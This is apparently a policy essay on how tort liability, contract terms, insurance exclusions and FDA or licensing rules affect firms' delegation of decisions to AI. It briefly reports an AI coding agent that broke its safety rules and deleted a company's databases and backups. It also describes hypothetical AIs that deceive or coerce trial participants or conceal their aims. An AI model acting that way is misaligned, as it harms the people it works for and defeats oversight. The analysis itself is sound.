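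Such terms leave the loss with the deployer, which should make it more cautious. The developer escapes the loss, even though it may be able to fix the model more cheaply than thousands of customers can check it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven factors for designing AI policy, including giving responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. If the deployer is judgment-proof, the victim may get nothing from either company.

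Deployers can use contracts to limit claims by their own customers. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Their contract required individual arbitration, a private alternative to court, and ruled out class actions. The US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against such clauses. Hardly anyone will arbitrate over $30, so a clause like this can bring c close to zero for small losses. It doesn't bind people who never agreed to the contract, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot.

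Congress could make some of these contract terms unenforceable. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, which would do so for terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The draft would also let a victim collect full damages from either the developer or the deployer if both contributed to the harm, which would help when one of the two is judgment-proof.

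### Losses that courts leave with the victim

American negligence law generally doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial loss. A gas leak that began in 2015 at the Aliso Canyon storage site, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of people from their homes for months. Local businesses sued over lost customers, but in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled against them because they had suffered no injury or property damage. If a firm's AI agent knocked a payment network offline for a day, shops that lost sales would probably face the same obstacle.

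Claimants also usually have to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused their loss. In the invented example from the first section, humans make a harmful error in 0.5% of cases and the AI in 1%, so half of the AI's errors are extra. If victims argue that the firm was careless to use the AI at all, and these error rates are their only evidence, each can show a 50% chance that a human would have avoided the error. That is just short of "more likely than not", so every claim fails and the firm pays nothing for doubling the number of errors. At an AI error rate of 1.1%, the chance rises to about 55% and every claim could succeed. Real claimants often have better evidence, such as a record of what the system got wrong in their case, but the firm usually holds that record.

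Governments have extra protection because people generally can't sue a state for damages without its consent. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without an employee looking at the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and found that about 93% were wrong. By then it had seized wages and tax refunds. The victims sued in 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that they could seek damages under the state constitution. The state then settled for $20 million. Taxpayers bore the cost, so the settlement put little direct pressure on the officials who had chosen the system.

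### Safe harbours and caps

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets a specified standard. A firm can already use compliance with industry standards as evidence that it was careful, but a court can decide that the whole industry was careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Going without one was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost, and the court found the tugboat's operator at fault. A full safe harbour would prevent a court from reaching that conclusion.

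Whether a safe harbour makes delegation safer depends on what the firm must do to qualify. The invented firm, with a liability share of 0.2, gains $19 a decision by delegating without a reviewer and $14 with one. If employing the reviewer protects it from all liability, it no longer pays for the errors that remain, so its gain with a reviewer rises to $34 and it hires one. If it can instead get the same protection without a reviewer, by buying a certificate for $2 a decision, it gains $57, the error rate stays at 1%, and its victims bear all of the harm.

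California considered a safe harbour in Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), by Senator Jerry McNerney. An earlier version would have let private organisations certify AI systems and, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, created a legal presumption that could protect developers of certified models in civil suits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different version on 9 September 2026. McNerney's office describes the signed law as a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and the functions the office lists do not include a defence against lawsuits. Newsom signed a companion law on AI auditors, AB 1405, the same day. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that neither law requires companies to get an audit, but that under one of them an audit can help reduce liability. This does not guarantee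 protection, but a favourable audit could still lower w by persuading a court that the firm was careful.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish technical information about those systems. Professionals would remain responsible for their own work, so the bill would do little to encourage them to delegate.

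The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI companies to accept rigorous safety certification, but they acknowledge that it would limit only the compensation, not the possible damage. A cap has the same effect as a lack of money. A developer worth $100 billion whose liability stops at $50 million has the same financial reason to prevent a $1 billion accident as the small firm in Shavell's problem.

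### Pre-emption of state law

Most of the liability rules that apply to AI in the United States are state law, which Congress can override. A broad attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, was narrower. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that for three years it would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, but not state laws on how the models are used.

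Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill, put the safety rules for the most powerful models in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, which should include ordinary negligence. California's AB 316 applies specifically to AI but concerns none of those three areas, so it would probably survive too. The effect on liability would be mostly indirect. Safety plans and incident reports help claimants show what a developer knew, so claimants would lose evidence if the federal requirements were weaker than the state ones.

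The July text would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and nobody could sue those auditors over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion of property after an auditor carelessly approved a model could recover nothing from the auditor. Without some protection, few auditors might accept work where one mistake could bankrupt them. But if the developer has run out of money, the immunity removes another possible source of compensation.

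Trahan has since changed course on pre-emption. In a summary she released on 19 November, the bill would set a minimum level of protection and leave more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

The Trump administration has tried to reach the same end without Congress. In December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI then sued over Colorado's AI Act, which required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law based on giving notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency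 Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lobbying can have a similar effect. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California's 2025 law on advanced AI lost liability provisions before it passed.

### Harm with no claimant

If an AI billing system overcharges a million customers by $3 each, they lose $3 million in total, but most won't notice and none has a reason to spend an afternoon disputing $3. A class action or a state lawsuit can help only if someone discovers the overcharges.

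The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear is harder to bring to court. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI that makes better decisions than they did. Applicants have nothing to complain about, and the officers generally can't sue because a machine does their job more cheaply. If most banks do this, fewer people will understand lending well enough to supervise it, and banks will depend less on people. The law doesn't treat this as an injury to anyone. It also falls outside the delegation condition, where L is the loss when a decision goes wrong. The harm builds up even if the AI makes no bad decisions, so a liability share of 1 wouldn't slow it.

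### Charging for near misses

Catastrophes pose a related problem, since after a large enough one there may be no solvent company to sue and no working court. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm that can be compensated and the case reveals that the developer was also running an uninsurable risk. The punitive damages would reflect that larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. A court could compensate the injured participants in the usual way, but the case would also show that the developer had released a system whose aims it couldn't control.

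In an invented example, a model has a flaw with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. The flaw also has a one-in-ten chance of first causing an accident that does $1 million of harm. If the developer owes only ordinary damages for the accident, its expected cost is $100,000. If the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost rises to about $100 million, which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe. Because the accident is much more likely than the catastrophe, the court can do this with a sum the developer might be able to pay. A developer with $50 million still could not pay it, so Weil also supports compulsory insurance.

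American constitutional law may not allow awards of this size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful, and in this example they are a thousand times the compensation. Weil has some support from *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case.

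The proposal also faces practical objections. A jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and changing the estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 would cut the award from $1 billion to $100 million. Developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses or settle quickly, even though regulators and other companies need to learn from near misses. The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first, and an AI system that was good at concealing its aims might not cause any.

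### Whether liability deters carelessness

All of this assumes that firms take more care when they expect to pay more. Researchers have tested that assumption most thoroughly on doctors, with mixed results.

Few injured patients sue. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared the records of more than 30,000 patients in New York hospitals with malpractice claims and estimated that only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligent care filed a claim. A careless doctor therefore has a small chance of paying for the harm. Many of the claims that patients did file involved care that the study's reviewers had not judged negligent, so doctors also have some chance of facing a claim when they were not careless.

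Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link with liability risk and five found limited evidence. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, however, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2006, and found that preventable harm in hospitals became more common there than in comparison states.

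*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) helps to explain the weak results. Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals, but their families could. The hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for the patients who couldn't sue, and those patients did no worse on the study's measures. Doctors responded to liability, but apparently by providing extra care that made little difference to patients.

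Doctors are an imperfect guide to how companies that deploy AI will respond to liability. Insurance pays most of doctors' damages, and professional standards give them other reasons to be careful. A company that runs one system across a million cases can also measure its errors and estimate its legal costs much better than a single surgeon can. It might still respond as the military hospitals did, by adding sign-offs and records that help its defense in court but catch few mistakes. That would raise V, the cost of checking, and slow delegation without making decisions safer.

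## What insurers will and will not cover

When a firm loses a lawsuit, its insurer often pays most of the damages, so the insurer has its own interest in how the firm makes decisions. It can charge more to cover a risky AI system, insist on human review before it offers cover, or refuse to cover AI at all. Refusal matters most when a third party requires the firm to be insured. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that financiers won't lease aircraft to an airline without adequate insurance. An airline that loses its cover may have to stop flying even if it is willing to take the risk.

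### How cover changes the decision to delegate

Insurance restrains delegation to AI only if its price or terms depend on whether a person or an AI makes the decision. Most policies that pay for AI losses don't mention AI. A policy that covers professional mistakes, for example, also covers those made by an AI because nothing excludes them. The industry calls this silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

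The invented firm from earlier sections shows why this matters. An employee costs $40 a decision and errs in 0.5% of cases, while the AI costs $1 and errs in 1%. A $25 reviewer brings the AI down to 0.5%, and each error does $20,000 of harm. Suppose the firm is liable for all of it and has a policy that pays 90% of each loss. The firm's cost per decision then depends on how the policy treats AI:

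| Who decides | Silent cover | Premium that reflects the risk | AI errors excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, 0.5% errors | $50 | $140 | $50 |
| AI with a reviewer, 0.5% errors | $36 | $126 | $126 |
| AI alone, 1% errors | $21 | $201 | $201 |
| AI alone, 0.3% errors | $7 | $61 | $61 |

The middle column includes the part of the premium that pays for expected losses. The other two columns leave out the premium because it is fixed and stays the same whoever decides. With silent cover, the firm lets the 1% AI decide alone, because the insurer pays for most of the extra errors. If the premium reflects the risk, the firm hires the reviewer. With an exclusion, the firm keeps the employee, whose mistakes the policy still covers.

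The last row shows a drawback of exclusions. An AI that errs in 0.3% of cases is safer than the employee, but using it would cost the firm $61 a decision, compared with $50 for using the employee. An exclusion can therefore slow delegation more than full liability does, even where delegation would reduce harm, but only if the firm knows about the exclusion.

### The 2026 exclusion forms

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes for the industry. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional forms for commercial general liability insurance, which protects businesses against claims by outsiders. Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, published Verisk's summary of what each removes when the harm arises out of generative AI:

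- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a firm's products and completed work.

According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google, alleging that Google's AI search summaries described a nonexistent state lawsuit against it. If a small firm's chatbot made a similar false statement about a competitor, CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could leave the firm to pay the claim alone.

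The wording is broad. ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, which would include most current agents as well as chatbots. National Law Review explains that "arising out of" is also broader than business people expect, because the AI need not be the only cause of the loss. But a separate National Law Review article, on healthcare, notes that a definition wide enough to include predictive text could be challenged as ambiguous, and ambiguous terms are interpreted against the insurer.

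None of the three forms would have affected a claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada, because general liability policies don't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss. Firms insure against those claims with errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

The insurer Berkley has written a much broader "absolute" exclusion for some of these policies, and for policies that protect directors and officers. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. According to Carrier Management, it also applies when a policyholder fails to spot AI content from somebody else. An accountant who relied on a supplier's figures without realising that a chatbot had produced them could lose cover.

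### How far insurers have adopted them

The ISO forms let insurers exclude AI, but much of the reporting on them is about insurers getting permission to do so rather than actually doing it. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damages from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. AIG made a similar request but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

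Some insurers have since started to use these AI exclusions. In August the broker Gallagher reported that they had begun to appear in general liability policies, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. A month later, Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, reported that most insurers still said nothing about AI. By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. These reports are impressions from the trade, not counts of policies. Aon's 90% figure doesn't show how common the exclusions are either, because it describes only the risk that insurers cover and could stay at 90% however many firms lost their cover.

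Verisk is also considering optional exclusions for AI agents, a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026. Since the existing forms probably already apply to most agents, the main effect might be to let insurers exclude agents while still covering chatbots. Unlike the present forms, this would make a firm's cover depend partly on how much it delegates to AI.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer did so. Marsh acts for the firms that buy insurance, so it has a commercial interest in broad cover. But an insurer that expects to lose clients may not use the exclusion forms, and competition would then weaken this brake on handing decisions to AI. *Broad AI Exclusions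 in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, describing "very limited claim activity to date". If he is right, insurers are limiting cover mainly because they fear future losses, since they have paid few claims so far.

### Why correlated losses frighten insurers

Insurers mainly fear that one fault will produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million AI loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will usually fall within about $10 million of that (one standard deviation), so with $130 million available the insurer could pay every claim in well over 99 years out of 100.

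Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same model, and that they lose money only when it fails. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The insurer needs about $10 billion to be sure of paying the claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer's annual costs rise by $500 million. Each firm would have to pay about $60,000 a year for cover against an average loss of $10,000. Selling more policies makes total losses easier to predict when they are independent, but here it increases the amount the insurer could lose at once.

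Real AI losses fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on, so a faulty update could affect many firms. But each company runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a second supplier ready. One appeals court ruling might also cause correlated losses by exposing thousands of policyholders to the same claim.

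An Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Some policies therefore exclude failures that hit many customers at once. Trout and colleagues warn that such exclusions are hard to apply, because without detailed logs it may be impossible to tell whether the underlying model failed or the firm set it up badly.

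Correlation between firms' losses does not change a single firm's delegation condition. The firm still faces a 1% chance of losing $1 million, whether or not 9,999 others lose the same amount that day, so it has little reason of its own to avoid the model that everyone else uses. Insurers want to limit correlated losses and could charge firms more for relying on a popular model, but they cannot do this under silent cover.

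### Cover written for AI

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a model for weaknesses before covering it and checks the client's risk management against international standards. It won't insure anything to do with medical diagnostics or mental health, according to Newsmax. Armilla's Phil Dawson described a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

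Testing makes this kind of cover a better brake than an exclusion, because the insurer can treat a careful firm differently from a careless one. Some car insurers already do something similar by charging less for automated driving. But insurers need a standard to test against, and one candidate is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes for firms that deploy AI agents. To get a certificate, a firm must reach minimum scores in outside tests, which testers repeat every quarter. The standard also includes specific safeguards against invented answers, such as filters that check an answer against its sources. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing AI doesn't mention invented answers. Trout and colleagues, who make this comparison, disclose that three of them, including Trout, work for the company behind AIUC-1.

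The amounts available are small. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Studer agrees that the market offers too little but says this is changing.

### When an authorised agent does the damage

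In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases in nine seconds. It also destroyed the backups, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. Nobody had attacked the company. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent broke its safety rules using an access token that allowed it to do far too much.

Several policies might pay a firm in PocketOS's position, and each has a weakness:

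| Policy | What it might pay for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Restoring data, lost income | Often requires unauthorised access, and the agent had valid access |
| Errors and omissions | Customers' claims over lost data | Customers must show that the firm did something wrong, and the policy may exclude AI |
| General liability | Claims for damaged property | Policies often don't count data as property, and CG 40 47 may apply |
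| Directors and officers | Claims that managers supervised the agent badly | An exclusion like Berkley's could remove them |
| The AI vendor's own policy | The firm's claim against the vendor | The contract may cap what the vendor owes |

Most managers would probably turn to their cyber policy. Some cyber policies cover "system failure" as well as intrusions, so a loss without an intruder may be covered, depending on the wording. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was an attack by somebody else's agent. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, suggests that the victim's cyber policy may well pay in such cases, because these policies respond to unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The company operating the agent has weaker cover. Its insurer might argue that the attack was intentional, which many policies exclude, although Stewarts thinks the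 policyholder should answer that only people can form an intention.

A firm may therefore have better protection against other people's agents than against its own. Cover can also weaken as a firm delegates more. The National Law Review article on healthcare describes a hypothetical AI note-taker that invents a detail in a patient's record, leading to a fatal misdiagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the mistake, malpractice insurance should pay as usual. If the note triggered a prescription with no doctor involved, it is less clear that anyone made a professional error for the policy to cover. This would give a hospital a reason to keep a doctor involved, though the doctor might do little more than sign.

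### Whether missing cover stops firms from delegating

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that firms may develop and adopt AI more slowly as insurers withdraw cover. Trout and colleagues recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and major construction projects and commercial flights abruptly halted until governments intervened. But those industries had lenders and rules that demanded insurance. No general law in the United States or the EU requires a firm to insure its AI agents, so a firm that loses its cover can usually carry on.

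Surveys show that businesses want this cover, but not that they wait for it before using AI. Trout and colleagues cite one in which over 90% of business leaders saw a need for insurance tailored to generative AI, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. In another, some 60% said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, though the reason was worry about errors and malfunctions. Business spending on the most advanced AI still more than quadrupled in 2025. Most policies at the time neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI, so the growth shows that firms didn't wait for explicit cover, but it doesn't prove that exclusions would have no effect.

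AI developers themselves have gone ahead without enough insurance. According to EconoFact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover as it might need for potential lawsuits, and that some AI companies had considered setting aside investors' money instead. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that other firms are looking at captives, which are insurers they own. A firm that knowingly carries its own risk still has a reason to pay for checks on its AI, unless it is judgment-proof (unable to pay damages awarded against it).

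A firm that doesn't know it has lost its cover will keep delegating decisions to AI as before. If an insurer adds an exclusion at renewal and nobody at the firm reads it, the firm still expects to pay only a small share of any harm. Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing cover quietly, through changed definitions and base forms, and that firms may find out only when they claim. Lucas reports that most clients haven't checked their cover for AI. In the example at the start of this section, such a firm would let the AI decide alone because it thinks this costs $21 a decision, when it actually costs $201.

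Some firms already appear to be paying for AI-related losses they might have expected insurance to cover. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance fully covered only just over half of those losses. A 2026 report by the think tank RAND, quoted in the Wall Street Journal article, describes a mismatch between "rapid enterprise adoption of AI" and a fragmented insurance market. This mismatch is evidence against the sceptics' argument, because businesses could hardly have adopted AI so quickly if they had all waited for insurers. The lack of cover may still slow adoption once a few insurers have publicly refused large claims, but businesses would then be learning from losses that the lack of cover had not prevented.

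### Insurers as regulators

Some researchers hope that insurers will also help make AI safer. An insurer loses money when its clients cause harm, so it has a reason to find out what makes an AI system safe and to demand it. Trout and colleagues compare this with the early days of electricity. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. Its mark became, in practice, a condition of getting cover, and building codes later required certified products.

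Malpractice insurers gave the American Society of Anesthesiologists access to their claims files, which it used to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices got premium cuts of 15% to 25%. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues credit this programme and similar efforts by insurers with much of the improvement. However, better monitoring equipment also spread in those years, and the society itself ran the research.

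Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, American professors of insurance law, argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that scholars have oversold the idea that insurers can regulate their clients' safety. They say insurers often lack the ability or incentive to make clients much safer, and that insurance can also make clients less careful. An insurer that can predict a risk can profit from it without reducing it. If an insurer pays for research into safer AI agents, its competitors can use the results for free.

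Cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI, mostly supports their doubts. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers kept their incident data to themselves for years and competed by asking little of their clients. They suggest that common minimum requirements could have spread basic protections, such as a second login step, before the surge in ransomware attacks that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information as protection against lawsuits. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes a similar failure before the 2008 financial crisis, when insurers covered mortgage investments they couldn't assess instead of demanding more transparency.

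Insurance can discourage a firm from looking for problems. The venture capitalist David Sacks, part of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that if a company reports a safety issue internally under a voluntary industry agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to its directors. He presented this as a way to make the agreement more enforceable, but it would also give directors a reason not to want such issues reported.

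For now, the doubts that insurers can regulate AI agents are more convincing, because insurers can't regulate agents they haven't asked about. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. This could change as insurers add questions about AI to their application forms. An inaccurate answer may give the insurer grounds to cancel the policy.

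If insurers do become good regulators of AI, businesses will probably delegate more decisions to it. Trout and colleagues call insurance "the great enabler" and note that electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear power until insurance limited their losses. Trout's company estimates that some $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on insurers making businesses confident enough to use AI. The safety conditions attached to this cover would mostly concern ordinary losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for disasters costing more than $50 billion, in which they include losing control of an AI system.

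## Decisions that need official approval or a licence

Courts and insurers can make delegation expensive, but an official rule can forbid it, however much money it would save. The rules work in different ways:

| Rule | What matters under it | Example | Effect of a better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the system | Whether the product is safe and effective for its stated use | Medical software | Approval becomes easier to get |
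| A licence that only people can hold | Whether the decision-maker has one | Prescribing drugs, practising law | None, unless officials change or waive the rule |
| A decision reserved for a person | Whether a person made it | A health insurer's denial of care in California | None, unless lawmakers change the rule |

Approval is mostly a fixed cost (F in the delegation condition), so it matters less as a firm automates more decisions. A law that reserves decisions for people adds a person's time, V, to every case. Requiring a licence that software can't hold effectively bans automation until a government waives the requirement.

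### Getting medical software approved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. If a company builds a program that reads patients' records and works out whether to change the dose of a blood pressure drug, what the company must prove depends largely on what it claims about the program. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that even lower-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its labels or marketing suggest that it makes clinical decisions.

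The program may not need approval if the company sells it as advice for doctors. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that passes four tests. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and it must support a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, without being meant to rely mainly on the software, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

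The FDA set out its current reading of these tests in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2022. Under the older version, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. The dosing program could therefore tell a doctor exactly what to prescribe without FDA review.

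The exemption ends if the program changes the dose itself, because no professional then reviews its reasoning. The company would need authorisation from the FDA, which it can seek by three main routes. It can get 510(k) clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, it can make a De Novo request. High-risk products need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

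In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, through its De Novo route, to check photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes without a clinician interpreting the image. The agency accepted evidence from a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics, reported by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The system caught 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it, beating targets fixed in advance. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and only with a particular camera. The system could refer patients to a specialist or recommend another test in a year, but it was not authorised to make treatment decisions.

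A company normally needs a new FDA clearance for any change to an authorised product that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 it has been able to ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes in advance, setting out what it will alter and how it will test the result. Such a plan suits a company that retrains a narrow model on new images. It is harder to use for a product built on a general-purpose model, because the developer may replace the model within months and the medical company can't describe the replacement beforehand.

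The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) submission within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. In the year to September 2026 it charged $26,067 for a 510(k) and $173,782 for a De Novo request, with discounts for small businesses. Spread over 100,000 patients, the De Novo fee comes to $1.74 per patient. The trial behind the application can cost far more, but that cost doesn't grow with the number of patients either. Approval therefore holds back small firms and rare uses more than it holds back a large firm automating a common decision.

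### How firms avoid or soften the review

Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that exempt software avoids both the initial review and the requirements that apply after a product goes on sale. Those include reporting serious injuries, so the FDA may never learn that an exempt product has started to fail. The exemption also depends on whether a doctor *could* review the recommendation, so the software still legally counts as advice even if busy doctors accept every recommendation and it makes the decisions in practice.

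The FDA also exempts low-risk products for "general wellness", and ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) reports that it kept this policy when it revised its guidance in January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner presented both January documents as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", and that the agency issued them without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. A day later, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). None of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

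Even a product that goes through review may not be tested much. Under 510(k), the company compares its product with an earlier one, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with something older. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third went back to products that contained no AI. A series of small, reasonable steps can therefore lead to a product with a function that nobody has tested from scratch.

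Staff shortages at a regulator can slow the handover of decisions to AI or make it easier. In February 2025 the FDA dismissed some of its medical device staff, including AI specialists, and within days asked many of them to return. An agency with too few reviewers takes longer to approve products, which delays companies that apply. It also has less time to pursue companies that never applied, which are more likely to be selling something risky as advice.

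### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Prescribing shows how a government can relax a licence rule. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, but in 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend state rules for companies testing AI. Its best-known test involves Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives the text of the 12-month contract they signed in October 2025, which can be extended once by up to 12 months.

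A patient proves their identity online and photographs the label on their medicine. The AI checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew don't include controlled substances or injections. Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, compared with $39 for one of its video appointments.

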